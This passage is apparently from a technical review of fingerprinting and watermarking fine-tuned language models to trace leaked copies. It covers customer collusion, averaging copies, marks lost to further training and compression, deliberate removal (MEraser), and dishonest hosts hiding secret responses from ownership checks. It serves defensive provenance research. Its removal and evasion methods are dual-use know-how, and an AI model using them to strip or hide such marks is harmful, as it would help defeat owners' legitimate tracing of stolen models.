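Hu and colleagues call this strong robustness, but the middle row is worrying because they have published their code and the opening instruction. A provider should at least write its own instruction and keep its settings private. As with fingerprint keys, it should also not reuse a set of questions once a hostile host has seen it.

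### What each kind can prove for a service

These inherited traits cannot identify a customer by themselves, because every copy of the same base model should share them. Building LLMPrint questions from one customer's finished copy would probably not help much, because closely related copies will tend to give the same answers to questions chosen so that their answers survive fine-tuning.

How useful a match with the base model is depends on who else has that model. If a provider has shared a private model with only three partners, a match shows that the suspect model came from it, and the provider can investigate those partners and the possibility of theft. A match with a public model such as Llama shows almost nothing, since anyone may have downloaded it.

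| Kind of mark | What the provider needs | What a match supports | Can it name the customer? | Main innocent or rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Answers to its secret keys | The suspect learned the provider's secret pairs | Yes, with different pairs for each customer | The provider chose the pairs after seeing the suspect's answers |
| Watermark in the weights | Enough of the suspect's text and the secret key; OpenStamp also needs both versions of the model | The suspect has the copy's bias | Yes, with a different secret for each customer, but untested with thousands | The suspect trained on the copy's answers |
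| Domain-Specific Watermark | About 1,000 answers on the marked subject | The suspect has the copy's bias on that subject | Yes, on the same condition | The suspect trained on the copy's answers about that subject |
| Weights, activations or refusal direction | The suspect's weights | The suspect descends from the base model | No | Someone else obtained the same base lawfully |
| Probing questions | Token probabilities, or about 30,000 text answers | The suspect probably descends from the base model | No | Someone else obtained the same base lawfully, or the match is a coincidence |

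## Telling customers apart when they pool their copies

Giving each customer different fingerprints lets a provider identify the source of a leak, but it also lets customers find them by comparing their copies. Comparing or combining copies to hide where they came from is called collusion.

Customers can run their copies side by side behind one website and, without knowing the keys, intervene whenever the answers differ. Nasery and colleagues consider groups that then give the most common answer, give the rarest one, or refuse to answer. If every fingerprint belongs to a single copy, three customers who follow the majority will never give a secret response, because the two copies without the fingerprint always outvote the third. The provider then detects nothing, however many fingerprints each copy contains.

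### Sharing fingerprints at random

Nasery and colleagues solve this by letting customers' fingerprints overlap. The provider prepares a pool of M fingerprints, includes each one in each new copy independently with probability p, and records which copies contain which fingerprints. To check a suspect model, the provider queries it with all M keys. Each time the model returns a fingerprint's secret response, every customer whose copy has that fingerprint gets one point. The customer with the highest score is the likely source.

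With M = 2,048 and p = 0.243, an average copy contains Mp, or about 498, of the fingerprints. If the suspect model is one customer's copy, that customer scores about 498. Any other customer's copy contains about 24.3% of the same fingerprints, so that customer scores Mp², or about 121.

Suppose three customers pool their copies. A given fingerprint is in all three copies with probability p³, so the copies share about 29 of the 2,048 fingerprints. All three copies give the same secret response to those 29 keys, so the customers can't find these fingerprints by comparing copies. The table gives the average scores if every fingerprint works.

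| What the suspect does | Secret responses | Score of each guilty customer | Score of an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one copy | 498 | 498 | 121 |
| Pools three copies and refuses when they disagree | 29 | 29 | 7 |
| Pools three copies and follows the majority | 304 | 212 | 74 |
| Pools three copies and follows the minority | 885 | 315 | 215 |

The guilty customers' lead is proportionally smallest in the last row, but even there the highest score among 2,000 innocent customers would be only about 260.

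The provider has to look at which customers have the fingerprints that respond, as well as how many respond. An unmarked model that samples its answers at random would also produce about 29 responses by accident, because Perinucleus responses have an average probability of 1.4%. Those responses would be spread over all the customers, at about seven each, whereas the 29 from the pooled copies all belong to the same three customers.

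A group can avoid identification somewhat better than with the strategies in the table by letting through a limited number of responses that only one member's copy gives, divided evenly among the members. This raises innocent customers' scores too, so the guilty ones stand out less. Even against this strategy, Nasery and colleagues identified a member of a three-customer group almost every time once the pool was larger than 2,048. Their method doesn't guarantee identifying the whole group, which is impossible in general without stronger assumptions.

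Sharing fingerprints also shortens the search. With ten unique keys for each of 2,048 customers, a full check takes 20,480 queries, ten times as many as with the shared pool. However, each shared key is present in about a quarter of all copies, so a host that publishes the keys it has received spoils them for about 500 customers' copies at once. A provider could prepare several pools and use up one per investigation. At 498 fingerprints per pool, the 24,576 that fitted into Llama-3.1-8B would fill 49 pools, although fewer fingerprints survive further training when a model has so many.

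### How large a group the scheme can handle

The guarantee assumes unanimous response, meaning that when every copy in the group gives the same output, the group gives it too. This is reasonable if the group has no other output to serve, but it doesn't account for fingerprints that a copy has lost. If each of the three customers first retrained their copy and kept a random 77% of its fingerprints, the number all three shared would fall from 29 to about 13. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of retraining and collusion to future work.

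Under this assumption, the pool size that guarantees catching at least one member is

M = O(2^K · K^(K+1) · log(N/δ))

where K is the largest group the provider wants to resist, N is the number of customers and δ is the chance of failure. The O means that the formula gives the rate of growth and leaves out a constant.

The steep growth in K comes from the fingerprints that all members share. The proof sets p to 1/(2K), so the chance that all K copies have a given fingerprint is 1/(2K)^K. For two customers that is one in 16, and for four it is one in 4,096. Putting the proof's own constants back in, with 2,048 customers and a 1% chance of failure, gives these sizes:

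| Customers in the group | Pool needed | Fingerprints in each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,700 | About 410 |
| 3 | About 33,500 | About 5,600 |
| 4 | About 847,000 | About 106,000 |

The guarantee is therefore feasible for three colluding customers but not for four, which would take over four times as many fingerprints per copy as anyone planted in these experiments. It is also very conservative, since a sixteenth of the stated pool was enough for three in practice. The service's total number of customers has little effect, and a service with a million would need a pool only about 50% larger.

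Nasery and colleagues don't expect large groups of customers to pool their copies in practice, because running K copies for every query costs K times as much. This is a good argument when a website keeps the copies separate, but it fails if the customers average their copies' weights, because the resulting single model costs no more to run than any of the originals.

### What survives when copies are averaged

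Averaging two copies halves any weight change that only one of them has. Nasery and colleagues tested a similar case by merging a model containing 1,024 fingerprints with its unmarked base. They found that 74% of the fingerprints still worked when the two models contributed equally, and 12% when the marked model contributed a fifth.

They give little importance to the lower figure, because a merge dominated by another model would lose much of what made the marked one valuable. Colluders don't have that problem, because five copies of the same private model should average to a model about as good as each of them, even though each contributes only a fifth. These figures suggest that merging two copies might leave most of both customers' fingerprints in place, while merging five might leave very few.

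Merging may weaken even the fingerprints that all the members share, because separate training runs can store the same answer through different weight changes, which may partly cancel when averaged. Nasery and colleagues did not merge several marked copies, so it isn't known whether unanimous response holds for a merged language model.

The best evidence comes from federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each trains its own copy and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them and returns an updated copy to everyone. Any participant could leak the model, so the server can put a different mark in each copy. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers with 20 participants. When they marked the copies in the usual way, averaging two copies damaged the marks more than any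 other change they compared, and the merged model classified ordinary photos as well as before.

Their remedy gives all the copies the same secret images but trains each copy to give them different labels. For every image, a secret setting decides how common each label is among the participants. When a suspect model gives a label that a fraction q of participants should have, each participant's score changes by

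+√((1 − q)/q) if their copy has that label, or −√(q/(1 − q)) if it doesn't.

A match on a label that only 10% of participants have adds 3 points, and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. If 50% have the label, a match adds 1 point and a mismatch subtracts 1. An innocent participant's score averages zero however common the label is. This method is a Tardos code, which comes from research on tracing leaked copies of digital media. It makes better use of the evidence than a plain count of matches because a rare match is stronger evidence of guilt.

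The code works only if the merged model gives a label that belongs to at least one colluder. Merging ordinary marked copies often produces a model that gives an unrelated label. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore simulate collusion during training. While marking a copy, the server averages it separately with each of five others, and penalises the copy if the averaged model gives neither owner's label. The server also adjusts the secret images to make the labels easier to learn.

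With 250 secret images, the finished system caught all 100 random pairs of colluders. It also caught every group of five on a task with 100 possible labels, but missed 54% of them on a task with ten. If the colluders also pruned and retrained the merged model, the system still usually caught groups of up to four on the larger task and up to three on the smaller. *ZK-Trace* (2026), another federated-learning design, reads its mark from the leaked weights. It also did worse against larger groups, tracing every group of two or three but only 70% of groups of five on a task of monitoring interference with satellite navigation, and 20% on an image task. Neither system wrongly accused anyone in these tests.

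Simulated merging should, in principle, carry over to language models. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested it only on classifiers and suggest that a generative model would need an extra component to turn its output into a label. A fingerprint whose response is a single token might not need one, since the token can serve as the label. The system did much better with 100 labels than with ten, so the thousands of tokens in a language model's vocabulary would probably also help.

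The timing is harder for a fine-tuning service to copy, because the server in federated learning keeps revising everyone's copy, while a service can't revise a copy it has already exported. It could train each new copy against archived older ones, but only the new copy would adapt. It would also need to save the keys as they were at delivery. When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues checked an early version of one merged model with secret images from the same stage of training, they missed 8% of pairs. With images from the end of training, they missed 72%.

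### Making merged copies useless

Another approach is to spoil the merged model so that nobody wants to use it. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that generate pictures from text. Each customer's copy hides a 48-bit number in every picture. When customers average two copies, the number in the merged model's pictures matches each customer's on only about 75% of the bits, and the pictures look as good as before.

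The 75% arises because two customers' random numbers agree on about half their bits, which the merged model keeps, and each customer matches about half of the rest. For larger groups, the measured matches are also close to what a majority vote on every bit would give, which is about 69% for five customers and 62% for ten. The merged model therefore retains some information about the colluders, but 48 bits are too few to use it. An unrelated customer will match 36 or more of the 48 bits by chance about four times in 10,000, which is too often for a service with thousands of customers.

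Fei and colleagues shuffle, rescale and flip the signs of some matching weights, differently for each customer. Each copy still produces the same pictures, but averaging copies makes the pictures worse. Suppose a model multiplies two of its weights together. One copy has 6 and 4, and another has −6 and −4, so both get 24. Averaging the copies gives weights of 0 and 0, whose product is 0. On a standard measure of picture error, where lower is better, a merger of two copies scored 79.5 with this protection and 23.6 without it.

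Rearranging the weights left the merged model's marks just as weak as before, so it doesn't identify any of the customers. It also doesn't protect against customers who run their copies side by side, because each copy still works normally by itself. A provider could combine it with randomly shared fingerprints, which do cover that case. The two shouldn't interfere, because rearranging the weights doesn't change the answers, but these experiments don't test them together.

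A similar method exists for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply the outputs of two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, insert a random matrix A and its inverse between them:

(X W_Q A)(A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ Xᵀ) = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

where X is the layer's input. The insertions cancel within one copy but not when somebody averages it with another. The researchers treat a second pair of matrices in the same way. In merged image classifiers, average accuracy fell from between 78% and 91% to 10% or less.

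Colluders may try to undo such a change by realigning the weights of two copies before they merge them. Wang and colleagues found that this almost completely defeated an earlier method called PaRaMS. In one set of mergers, PaRaMS had cut accuracy from 78.1% to 5.9%, and realignment brought it back to 77.8%. With Wang and colleagues' own method, realigned mergers averaged no more than 22.5% accuracy on any set of tasks. But they tested only realignment that uses no training data, and colluding customers have training data.

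They also tested a small text model and left large language models for later. Llama and many similar models rotate the outputs of W_Q and W_K according to each word's position before multiplying them. An arbitrary A then no longer cancels, so the provider would have to choose from a narrower set of matrices, though the second pair doesn't have this problem.

None of this suits a service that exports only adapters, since the matching changes have to be made in the base model as well. When Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, applied Wang's method to adapters alone, average accuracy fell from 88% to about 6% before any merging. Their own method, TRAP², trains the adapter to work only at full strength. If ΔW is the change that the adapter makes to the base weights W₀, training minimises

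L(W₀ + ΔW) − λ · L(W₀ + s · ΔW)

where L is the error on the customer's task, s is a random strength other than 1, and λ sets how strongly to penalise good performance at the wrong strength. Averaging two adapters halves the strength of each, so both should fail.

This worked on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of mathematics problems. The protected adapters did about as well as ordinary ones when used alone, but accuracy collapsed across a wide range of mixtures with another adapter. Each training step took 1.72 times as long, and λ had to be tuned for every dataset.

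TRAP² protects against mixing adapters for different tasks, but it probably wouldn't stop customers from averaging differently marked copies of one trained adapter. Those copies are nearly identical, so their average is almost the same adapter at full strength. TRAP² would also frustrate honest customers who want to combine their own adapters or use one at reduced strength.

### Marks for each customer or for each job

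Most of this research assumes that the copies differ only in their marks, but a fine-tuning service's copies also differ because their owners supplied different data. A law firm's copy and a retailer's copy will answer many questions differently, so a difference doesn't prove that the owners have found a fingerprint. A website that refused to answer whenever the two copies differed would refuse too often to be useful. Averaging the copies would probably also weaken both specialities.

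The protection is weaker for questions far from either customer's business, such as the one about the heron, because both copies still answer them much like the base model. This is another reason to include some keys close to the customer's own subject, even though those keys are more likely to make the copy worse at its work.

When the base model is public, every customer can compare their copy with an unmarked model. If a colluding group includes that model in its comparison, no fingerprint appears in every model compared, and the guarantee for randomly shared fingerprints no longer holds. Resistance to collusion is therefore worth adding mainly when the provider delivers the full weights of a private model.

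A single customer with several copies may be more dangerous than a group of customers who combine theirs. A customer who submits the same job twice gets two copies trained on the same data, and if the provider marks each job differently, the marks will be among the clearest differences between the copies. The provider should therefore give all of a customer's copies the same selection of marks from the pool, so that a second copy reveals almost nothing new about the mark.

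If all of a customer's copies carry the same fingerprints, the provider can't use them to tell which job produced a leaked copy, though its archive or download records may show that. If the customer wants to distinguish between departments, the provider can add a few fingerprints specific to each job. Someone with several copies may find these, but the customer-wide fingerprints would remain hidden. The provider should also put every pool of fingerprints it expects to need into the first copy, because switching to a new pool later would make the customer's old and new copies differ.

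A customer can open several accounts and pool the differently marked copies. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues warn that one participant in federated learning could similarly pose as two, and there the server never sees anybody's data. A fine-tuning service sees the data, so it can notice when two accounts upload nearly identical files. It shouldn't automatically give both the same mark, because they may belong to unrelated customers who downloaded the same public dataset, and the provider then couldn't tell them apart. It should find out who the account holders are before releasing the second copy.

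## Loss of the mark through further training

A single customer can lose or remove a mark by training a copy further, whereas pooling copies takes at least two customers. The loss is often accidental. For example, a retailer might train the model it bought last year on this year's complaints, overwriting fingerprints that nobody at the company knew about. In other cases, someone suspects that the copy is marked and trains it further to remove the mark.

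Once a mark is lost, the provider can't easily tell whether ordinary training erased it or someone removed it deliberately, because either way the model no longer gives the expected responses to the keys. Before release, the provider can measure the two risks separately. To test for accidental loss, it can train a marked copy on ordinary data, as a customer might, and count the fingerprints that still work. To test for deliberate removal, it can give a marked copy to staff who know the marking method but not the keys, and ask them to erase the mark without spoiling the model.

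### How many fingerprints survive ordinary training

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues ran an early test of whether a model loses its fingerprints through further training that isn't meant to remove them. They planted between 64 and 8,192 fingerprints in versions of Mistral 7B, an open model, and then trained each version for three passes on about 50,000 general instructions. Ordinary abilities stayed within 5% of the original model's, even with 8,192 fingerprints.

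| Fingerprints planted | Still working afterwards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

As more fingerprints are added, the number that survive further training rises but the share that survive falls. Nasery and colleagues also saw this pattern in their experiments and traced it to the safeguards that protect a model's ordinary abilities. With these safeguards, a model with more fingerprints learns each one less firmly, so it gives each fingerprint's response a lower probability. Suppose later training divides the odds of every fingerprint response by five. A response that starts at 95% falls to 79% and is still the model's first choice, but one that starts at 60% falls to 23% and is probably less likely than an ordinary answer.

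Nasery and colleagues compared forgotten fingerprints with retained ones. Both kinds of text were about equally predictable to the original model, but the marked model assigned the forgotten responses a lower probability even before any further training. A provider can therefore check these probabilities before delivery to find the weakest fingerprints, then train the model on them again or drop them from its records.

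Planting more fingerprints allows more checks, but each check becomes weaker because a smaller share of the fingerprints still works. In Cheng and colleagues' test, a provider that tried 20 keys would get about 14 correct responses with 1,024 fingerprints planted. With 8,192 it would get about three, and roughly one check in 22 would find none.

Perinucleus fingerprints, whose responses are already plausible outputs for the model, survived much better in their inventors' tests. More than 60% of 8,192 fingerprints survived, or over 4,900, compared with 1,171 in the earlier experiment. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Nasery and colleagues used a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained it for two passes instead of three. When they compared designs under identical conditions, with 1,024 fingerprints and the safeguards on, 77% of the Perinucleus pairs survived, against 8.9%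 of pairs that joined a natural key to a random response.

Other teams have had less success with Perinucleus. Sun and colleagues planted 1,024 of these fingerprints in Qwen2.5-3B, trained the model on four public datasets in turn, and couldn't identify it after any of them. Gloaguen and colleagues had already seen such fingerprints fail in 17 of 18 runs. Sun and colleagues' model may have learned its fingerprints less thoroughly because they were planted through LoRA. Its small size probably isn't the reason, since a Llama model with only 1 billion weights kept nearly half of its 8,192 fingerprints in Nasery and colleagues' tests. A service that exports adapters should therefore run its own test before relying on the 77% figure.

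### Which later changes do the most damage

More training removes more fingerprints, but each additional example has less effect. Nasery and colleagues found that persistence fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 examples lowers it about as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000.

The subject of the training data also affects how well the mark survives. A mathematics dataset four times as large as the general one did less damage, probably because mathematics problems look less like the keys. Keys close to the customer's own subject are harder for a host to avoid, but further training may erase them more easily because they are closest to whatever the customer trains on next. A provider should plant some keys close to that subject and some far from it, and record the survival of each kind separately.

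Watermarks are sensitive to the same things. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* reports a broad set of tests on Llama 2 7B. The table shows the share of texts marked with the trained-in green list that the test detected at a 5% false-positive rate. All the texts were continuations of news articles.

| Change to the marked model | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 98% to 99% |
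| Deleting half the weights | 98% to 100% |
| 2,500 steps on mathematics, LoRA | 99% |
| 2,500 steps on mathematics, all weights | 55% |
| 2,500 steps on web text, LoRA | 52% |
| 500 steps on web text, all weights | 35% |
| 2,500 steps on web text, all weights | 22% |
| Equal merge with the original model | 50% |
| Merge with 90% of the original model | 4% |

Compression does little harm to the watermark because its designers try to keep the model's behaviour unchanged. After LoRA training on mathematics, the watermark had weakened considerably in the model's answers to mathematics questions, so the 99% figure for that training is less reassuring than it looks.

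Longer watermark training helps the mark survive further training, but it takes much more computation. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, a much smaller model, the same team increased watermark training from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. This raised the detection rate after 2,500 steps of further training on mathematics from 48% to 81%, at a 1% false-positive rate. After the same number of steps on web text, the increase was smaller, from 47% to 63%.

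Compression removes fingerprints more often than watermarks. In Sun and colleagues' tests, all six marking schemes survived rounding to 8 bits in all three models. At 4 bits, Perinucleus failed in two models and Instructional Fingerprinting in one. When the researchers deleted half the weights, both schemes failed in every model. A customer who rounds a model to 4 bits just to fit it on a cheaper machine may therefore remove the fingerprint unintentionally.

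Merging a marked model with a different model removes more fingerprints than merging it with the unmarked base. Nasery and colleagues found that 61% of Perinucleus fingerprints survived an equal merge with the instruction-tuned version of Llama, compared with 74% for the base.

The largest gap in the evidence is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* left it out because few people then used it on open models. *AttnDiff* (2026) notes that intrinsic fingerprints can be brittle under preference optimisation, a related method that trains on which answers people prefer, but does not report how many planted marks survive. Reinforcement learning may barely affect the model's response to the heron question, which has nothing to do with the reward. But it can also teach a model to reason at length before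 answering, and a check that looks for the response in the first word would then fail.

### Why the published results disagree

Several teams have trained marked models on ordinary instructions and reached opposite conclusions about the same two schemes. Their papers include *KinGuard*, the work by Sun and colleagues, *DNF* (2026), *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) and *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Some of these papers call Chain & Hash "HashChain".

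| Test | Chain & Hash | Instructional Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| *KinGuard* | Erased | Unreliable |
| *DNF* | 0% survived | 100% survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0% survived | 100% survived |
| Sun and colleagues | Identified after two of four datasets | Identified after three of four datasets |
| *Inhibitory Attacks* | Not removed | Not removed |

The results disagree partly because the papers score success differently. Sun and colleagues count Instructional Fingerprinting as a success if any one of eight keys works, and Chain & Hash as one if two of ten do. *DNF* reports the share of keys that work. The models, datasets and training runs also differ.

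Still, Instructional Fingerprinting generally survives further training better than Chain & Hash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because all its keys lead to the same response, so the model learns one general behaviour that small updates don't easily remove. Chain & Hash gives different keys different responses, and the model has to learn each pairing separately. A fine-tuning service can't simply copy Instructional Fingerprinting's design, though, because a shared response doesn't distinguish between customers.

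The merging results are even harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues merged marked models with a mathematics model, which erased Instructional Fingerprinting but left more than half of the Chain & Hash fingerprints intact. In *CTCC* (2025), Chain & Hash was the most fragile scheme and failed even when the marked model made up 80% of the merge. *DNF* found Instructional Fingerprinting much more robust to merging. One paper's robustness table is therefore not enough for a provider to choose a scheme, particularly when the paper proposes a rival one.

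### Deliberate removal

Zhang and colleagues introduced MEraser, a training method designed to remove fingerprints. They tested it on three schemes that work like backdoors: Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, and UTF, which uses under-trained tokens. They planted each fingerprint in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and AmberChat 7B. In all nine combinations, MEraser reduced the share of working fingerprints from 100% to zero.

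The method used fewer than 1,000 training examples. It requires the model's weights, but not the secret keys, the responses or any knowledge of which layers hold the mark. Zhang and colleagues also made a reusable version that works on further copies without retraining each one. This version erased every fingerprint in most cases, but in one case, 37.5% of the UTF fingerprints survived.

Scores on standard benchmarks changed little. Perplexity (lower is better) fell for the models marked with UTF and Chain & Hash, probably because planting the fingerprints had damaged them and the extra training repaired some of the damage. It rose by 52% to 114% for the models marked with Instructional Fingerprinting, so removing the most persistent of the three marks made the models considerably worse on this measure.

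*Inhibitory Attacks* reports a separate test of MEraser, which suppressed 90% to 100% of fingerprints from three schemes, two of which Zhang and colleagues had also used. But MEraser needed different settings for each scheme, and someone who doesn't know which scheme a copy contains would struggle to find settings that remove the mark and keep the model useful. Providers therefore have a reason to keep their choice of scheme private and perhaps to plant two different kinds of mark. The paper also describes ways to suppress fingerprints without changing any weights.

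Someone without the keys also cannot directly check whether the removal has worked. Zhang and colleagues could stop when the count reached zero because they had planted the fingerprints themselves. A dishonest customer has to guess, and may stop too early or keep training until the model gets worse. However, a host that has logged an earlier check has a few keys to test with.

These results don't settle how well larger sets of fingerprints or other kinds of mark would hold up. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Perinucleus or statistical watermarks. Bakshi and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries to erase a watermark by training the model further on web text. All four watermarks they compared weakened, OpenStamp the least.

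### Newer defences

Several designs from 2026 spread the mark more widely through the model's behaviour. *KinGuard* teaches the model a body of private knowledge instead of isolated pairs. After ordinary training, it kept more of its fingerprints than the schemes it was compared with. It kept nearly all of them when the researchers merged the marked model with a mathematics model in varying proportions. PROSE, by Sun and colleagues, marks how a model builds its conclusions. It passed after training on all four datasets, including one on the marked subject.

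Sun and colleagues' results also show why these successes need independent confirmation. In the same test, a watermark confined to mathematics failed after training on three of the four datasets, although Gloaguen and colleagues, who invented this type of watermark, had detected theirs after every training run.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* also tests its watermark on models that have been merged more than once, as could easily happen when hobbyists combine one another's models. Unlike earlier watermarks, it held up in every realistic scenario the researchers tried.

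A mark that survives ordinary training may not survive an attack. The meta-learning version of Perinucleus, which kept 99.3% of its fingerprints, simulates only training on general data. Nasery and colleagues assume that the customer doesn't know what the fingerprints look like. Sun and colleagues leave open what happens if an attacker works out some of PROSE's secret sentence structures and trains against them.

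If someone has erased the planted mark, a provider that has the suspect model's weights can still look for traits inherited from the base model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) introduces TrFP, which compares how two models' internal computations unfold. Its similarity score stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model in the test, while two methods that compare weights gave clearly lower scores for some heavily trained models. TrFP would identify the base model but not the customer, so the provider would still need its archive of delivered copies.

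### How delivery changes the risk

A customer of a hosted-only service can train its copy further only by uploading more data. The provider sees the data, controls the training, and can test the fingerprints after every training job. If some have stopped working, it can plant them again before deploying the new version. The customer also gains little by removing the mark, because it can't download the model.

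The provider can also use hosted customers' training jobs to estimate how often customers remove fingerprints unintentionally. Each time a customer updates a copy, the provider can record how many fingerprints survived training on real business data. After a few hundred jobs, it would know far more about its marks than it could learn from public datasets.

A customer with the full weights can train the model further in private, as often and for as long as it likes. The provider finds out only if the copy turns up somewhere, so it has to do all its testing of the mark before delivery. Removal of the mark is the greatest concern in this case, because the private model is valuable enough to justify the effort.

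Deliberate removal hardly matters for an adapter trained on a public base model, since the customer can train an unmarked one instead. Accidental loss still matters if the customer has paid for the mark as protection against theft, because the customer's own routine updates could erase it.

### A test to run before release

A provider can't fully test every copy it sells, but it can fully test a group of trial copies for each combination of base model and marking method. It can then give each customer's copy only a quick check that all its fingerprints work.

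The published tests suggest a reasonable range of further training. *CTCC* used datasets of 6,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) trained its models as aggressively as it could without breaking them, to make the test hard.

| Later change | What to simulate |
|---|---|
| Customer's next update | New examples from the customer's field, with separate counts for keys inside and outside that field |
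| General retraining | About 50,000 mixed instructions for three passes, with a count after each pass |
| Specialised retraining | A large dataset on one subject, such as mathematics |
| Full training | The three runs above with LoRA and again with all weights, if the customer could do either |
| Compression | Rounding to 8 and 4 bits; deleting 20% and 50% of the weights |
| Merging | Mergers with the base and with another model, with the marked copy contributing from 90% down to 50% |
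| Reinforcement learning | A short run on a task the customer is likely to choose |
| Combined changes | General retraining followed by rounding to 4 bits |
| Deliberate removal | An attempt by staff who have the weights and know the method but not the keys |

Each trial copy needs an unmarked twin, trained on the same customer data and put through the same later changes. For both models, the provider should record:

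- the number and share of keys that get the right response, under the sampling settings a host might use;
- the probability of each response before and after the change;
- scores on general benchmarks and on the customer's own held-out examples.

Each trial copy's unmarked twin shows how often a model without the mark gives the right responses by chance, and how much of any lost ability comes from the mark. If each trial copy goes through ten training runs of two hours each on one chip, 30 copies need 600 chip-hours, or $1,200 at $2 an hour. Training the twins as well doubles that. Even if all 30 copies pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 copies, all of them passing.

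The pass mark should be based on the check the provider plans to use later. Suppose it will try 20 Perinucleus keys and require at least seven correct responses. An unmarked model with a 3% chance of answering each key correctly would pass about once in 800,000 checks. A marked copy would pass 99% of the time if 60% of its fingerprints survive, 94% if half survive, and 21% if a quarter survive.

For this check, the provider should stop the release if any ordinary change leaves the worst trial copy with fewer than 60% of its fingerprints. It could then strengthen the mark, at some risk to the model's abilities, or plan to use more keys in each check. It should also stop the release if an unmarked twin gives seven correct responses, or if the marked copy does worse on the customer's task than the contract allows.

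Deliberate removal needs a different rule, because a provider that insisted on a mark nobody could remove might never release anything. The mark is good enough if the provider's staff can erase it only by making the model noticeably worse. If they can erase it with almost no harm to the model, the provider should host the model itself or tie the weights to approved hardware, rather than hand over private weights with the mark as their main protection. It can still release an adapter for a public base model, as long as it tells the customer that the mark will catch careless thieves but probably not determined ones.

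## Hiding the mark while serving the model

A host that runs a marked copy behind a website can hide the mark without removing it from the weights. The provider sees only the answers that the host sends back, so a black-box check fails if the host keeps the secret response out of them. The host can refuse a suspicious query, influence which words the model picks, or edit the finished text.

Some hosts hide the mark by accident. Most chatbots run under a standing instruction, for example to mention the company's name. Nasery and colleagues, in their work on Perinucleus sampling, found that adding an instruction cut the share of working fingerprints from 99% to 55%. When they included a range of such instructions in the training data used to plant the fingerprints, the share rose back to 98.5%. A provider can take this precaution with every copy, but a host that hides the mark on purpose is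 much harder to counter.

### Ten schemes against a dishonest host

The main evidence comes from *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (September 2025). Nasery and colleagues tested ten published schemes by acting as a host that has the weights and knows the method but not the secret keys. They used chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and generally planted 16 or 128 fingerprints.

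They measured the share of keys that fail to identify the model while the host interferes. If a copy has 16 fingerprints and the host hides the responses to 12 of them, the score is 75%. They also measured how much ability the model kept, using its average accuracy on four benchmarks covering instruction following, school mathematics, difficult science questions and trivia. They ran these benchmarks on unmarked models, to separate the ability lost by hiding a mark from any lost by planting it.

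In the host's best results, every key failed in eight of the schemes, 94% failed in EditMF, and 65% failed in Domain-Specific Watermarks. The last column gives the results when the owner accepted looser matches.

| Scheme and type of mark | Weaknesses | Keys that failed | With looser matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting: jumbled keys with one shared response | Exact wording, confidence, unnatural keys, traces | 100% | 100% |
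| Chain & Hash: unusual questions with random words as responses | Exact wording, confidence | 100% | 95% |
| Perinucleus: natural keys with plausible but uncommon responses | Exact wording, confidence, traces | 100% | 100% |
| ImF: natural requests with longer, relevant responses | Exact wording, confidence | 100% | 100% |
| FPEdit: pairs of short phrases, planted by editing weights | Exact wording | 100% | About 90% |
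| EditMF: made-up facts about made-up novels | Exact wording | 94% | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama |
| MergePrint: meaningless strings, trained in to survive merging | Exact wording, confidence, unnatural keys | 100% | Host refuses the key |
| RoFL: meaningless strings that the model already answers distinctively | Unnatural keys | 100% | Host refuses the key |
| ProFLingo: odd prefixes that make the model get simple facts wrong | Unnatural keys | 100% | Host refuses the key |
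| Domain-Specific Watermarks: a bias in answers on one subject | Traces | 65% | No fixed wording to match |

Hiding the marks usually cost the host less than 10% of the model's ability. Refusing unnatural keys cost it almost nothing.

However, a host that hides most of the responses can still be caught. If 95% of 128 Chain & Hash keys fail, about six still work. A provider that tried ten keys would have only about a 9% chance of getting the two correct responses the inventors require, but one that tried all 128 would almost certainly get them. Two matches out of 128 are weaker evidence than two out of ten, especially if the responses are common words. One secret response in the evaluation was "Every", which an unmarked model could easily use.

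### Reliance on exact wording

Seven of the schemes train the model to give a set response, which the owner then checks for strictly or loosely. For the heron question, a strict check requires the answer to begin with "eleven brass buttons", a looser one accepts the phrase anywhere in the answer, and the loosest accepts any answer that mentions brass.

Looser checks are harder to evade. In one test of Instructional Fingerprinting, the simplest interference hid 80% of fingerprint responses from an owner who required them at the start of the answer, but only 38% from an owner who searched the whole answer for a keyword. More elaborate interference hid 87.5% from the keyword search. Hiding 90% of FPEdit's phrases from a search of the whole answer required the host to accept a loss of about 10% of the model's ability.

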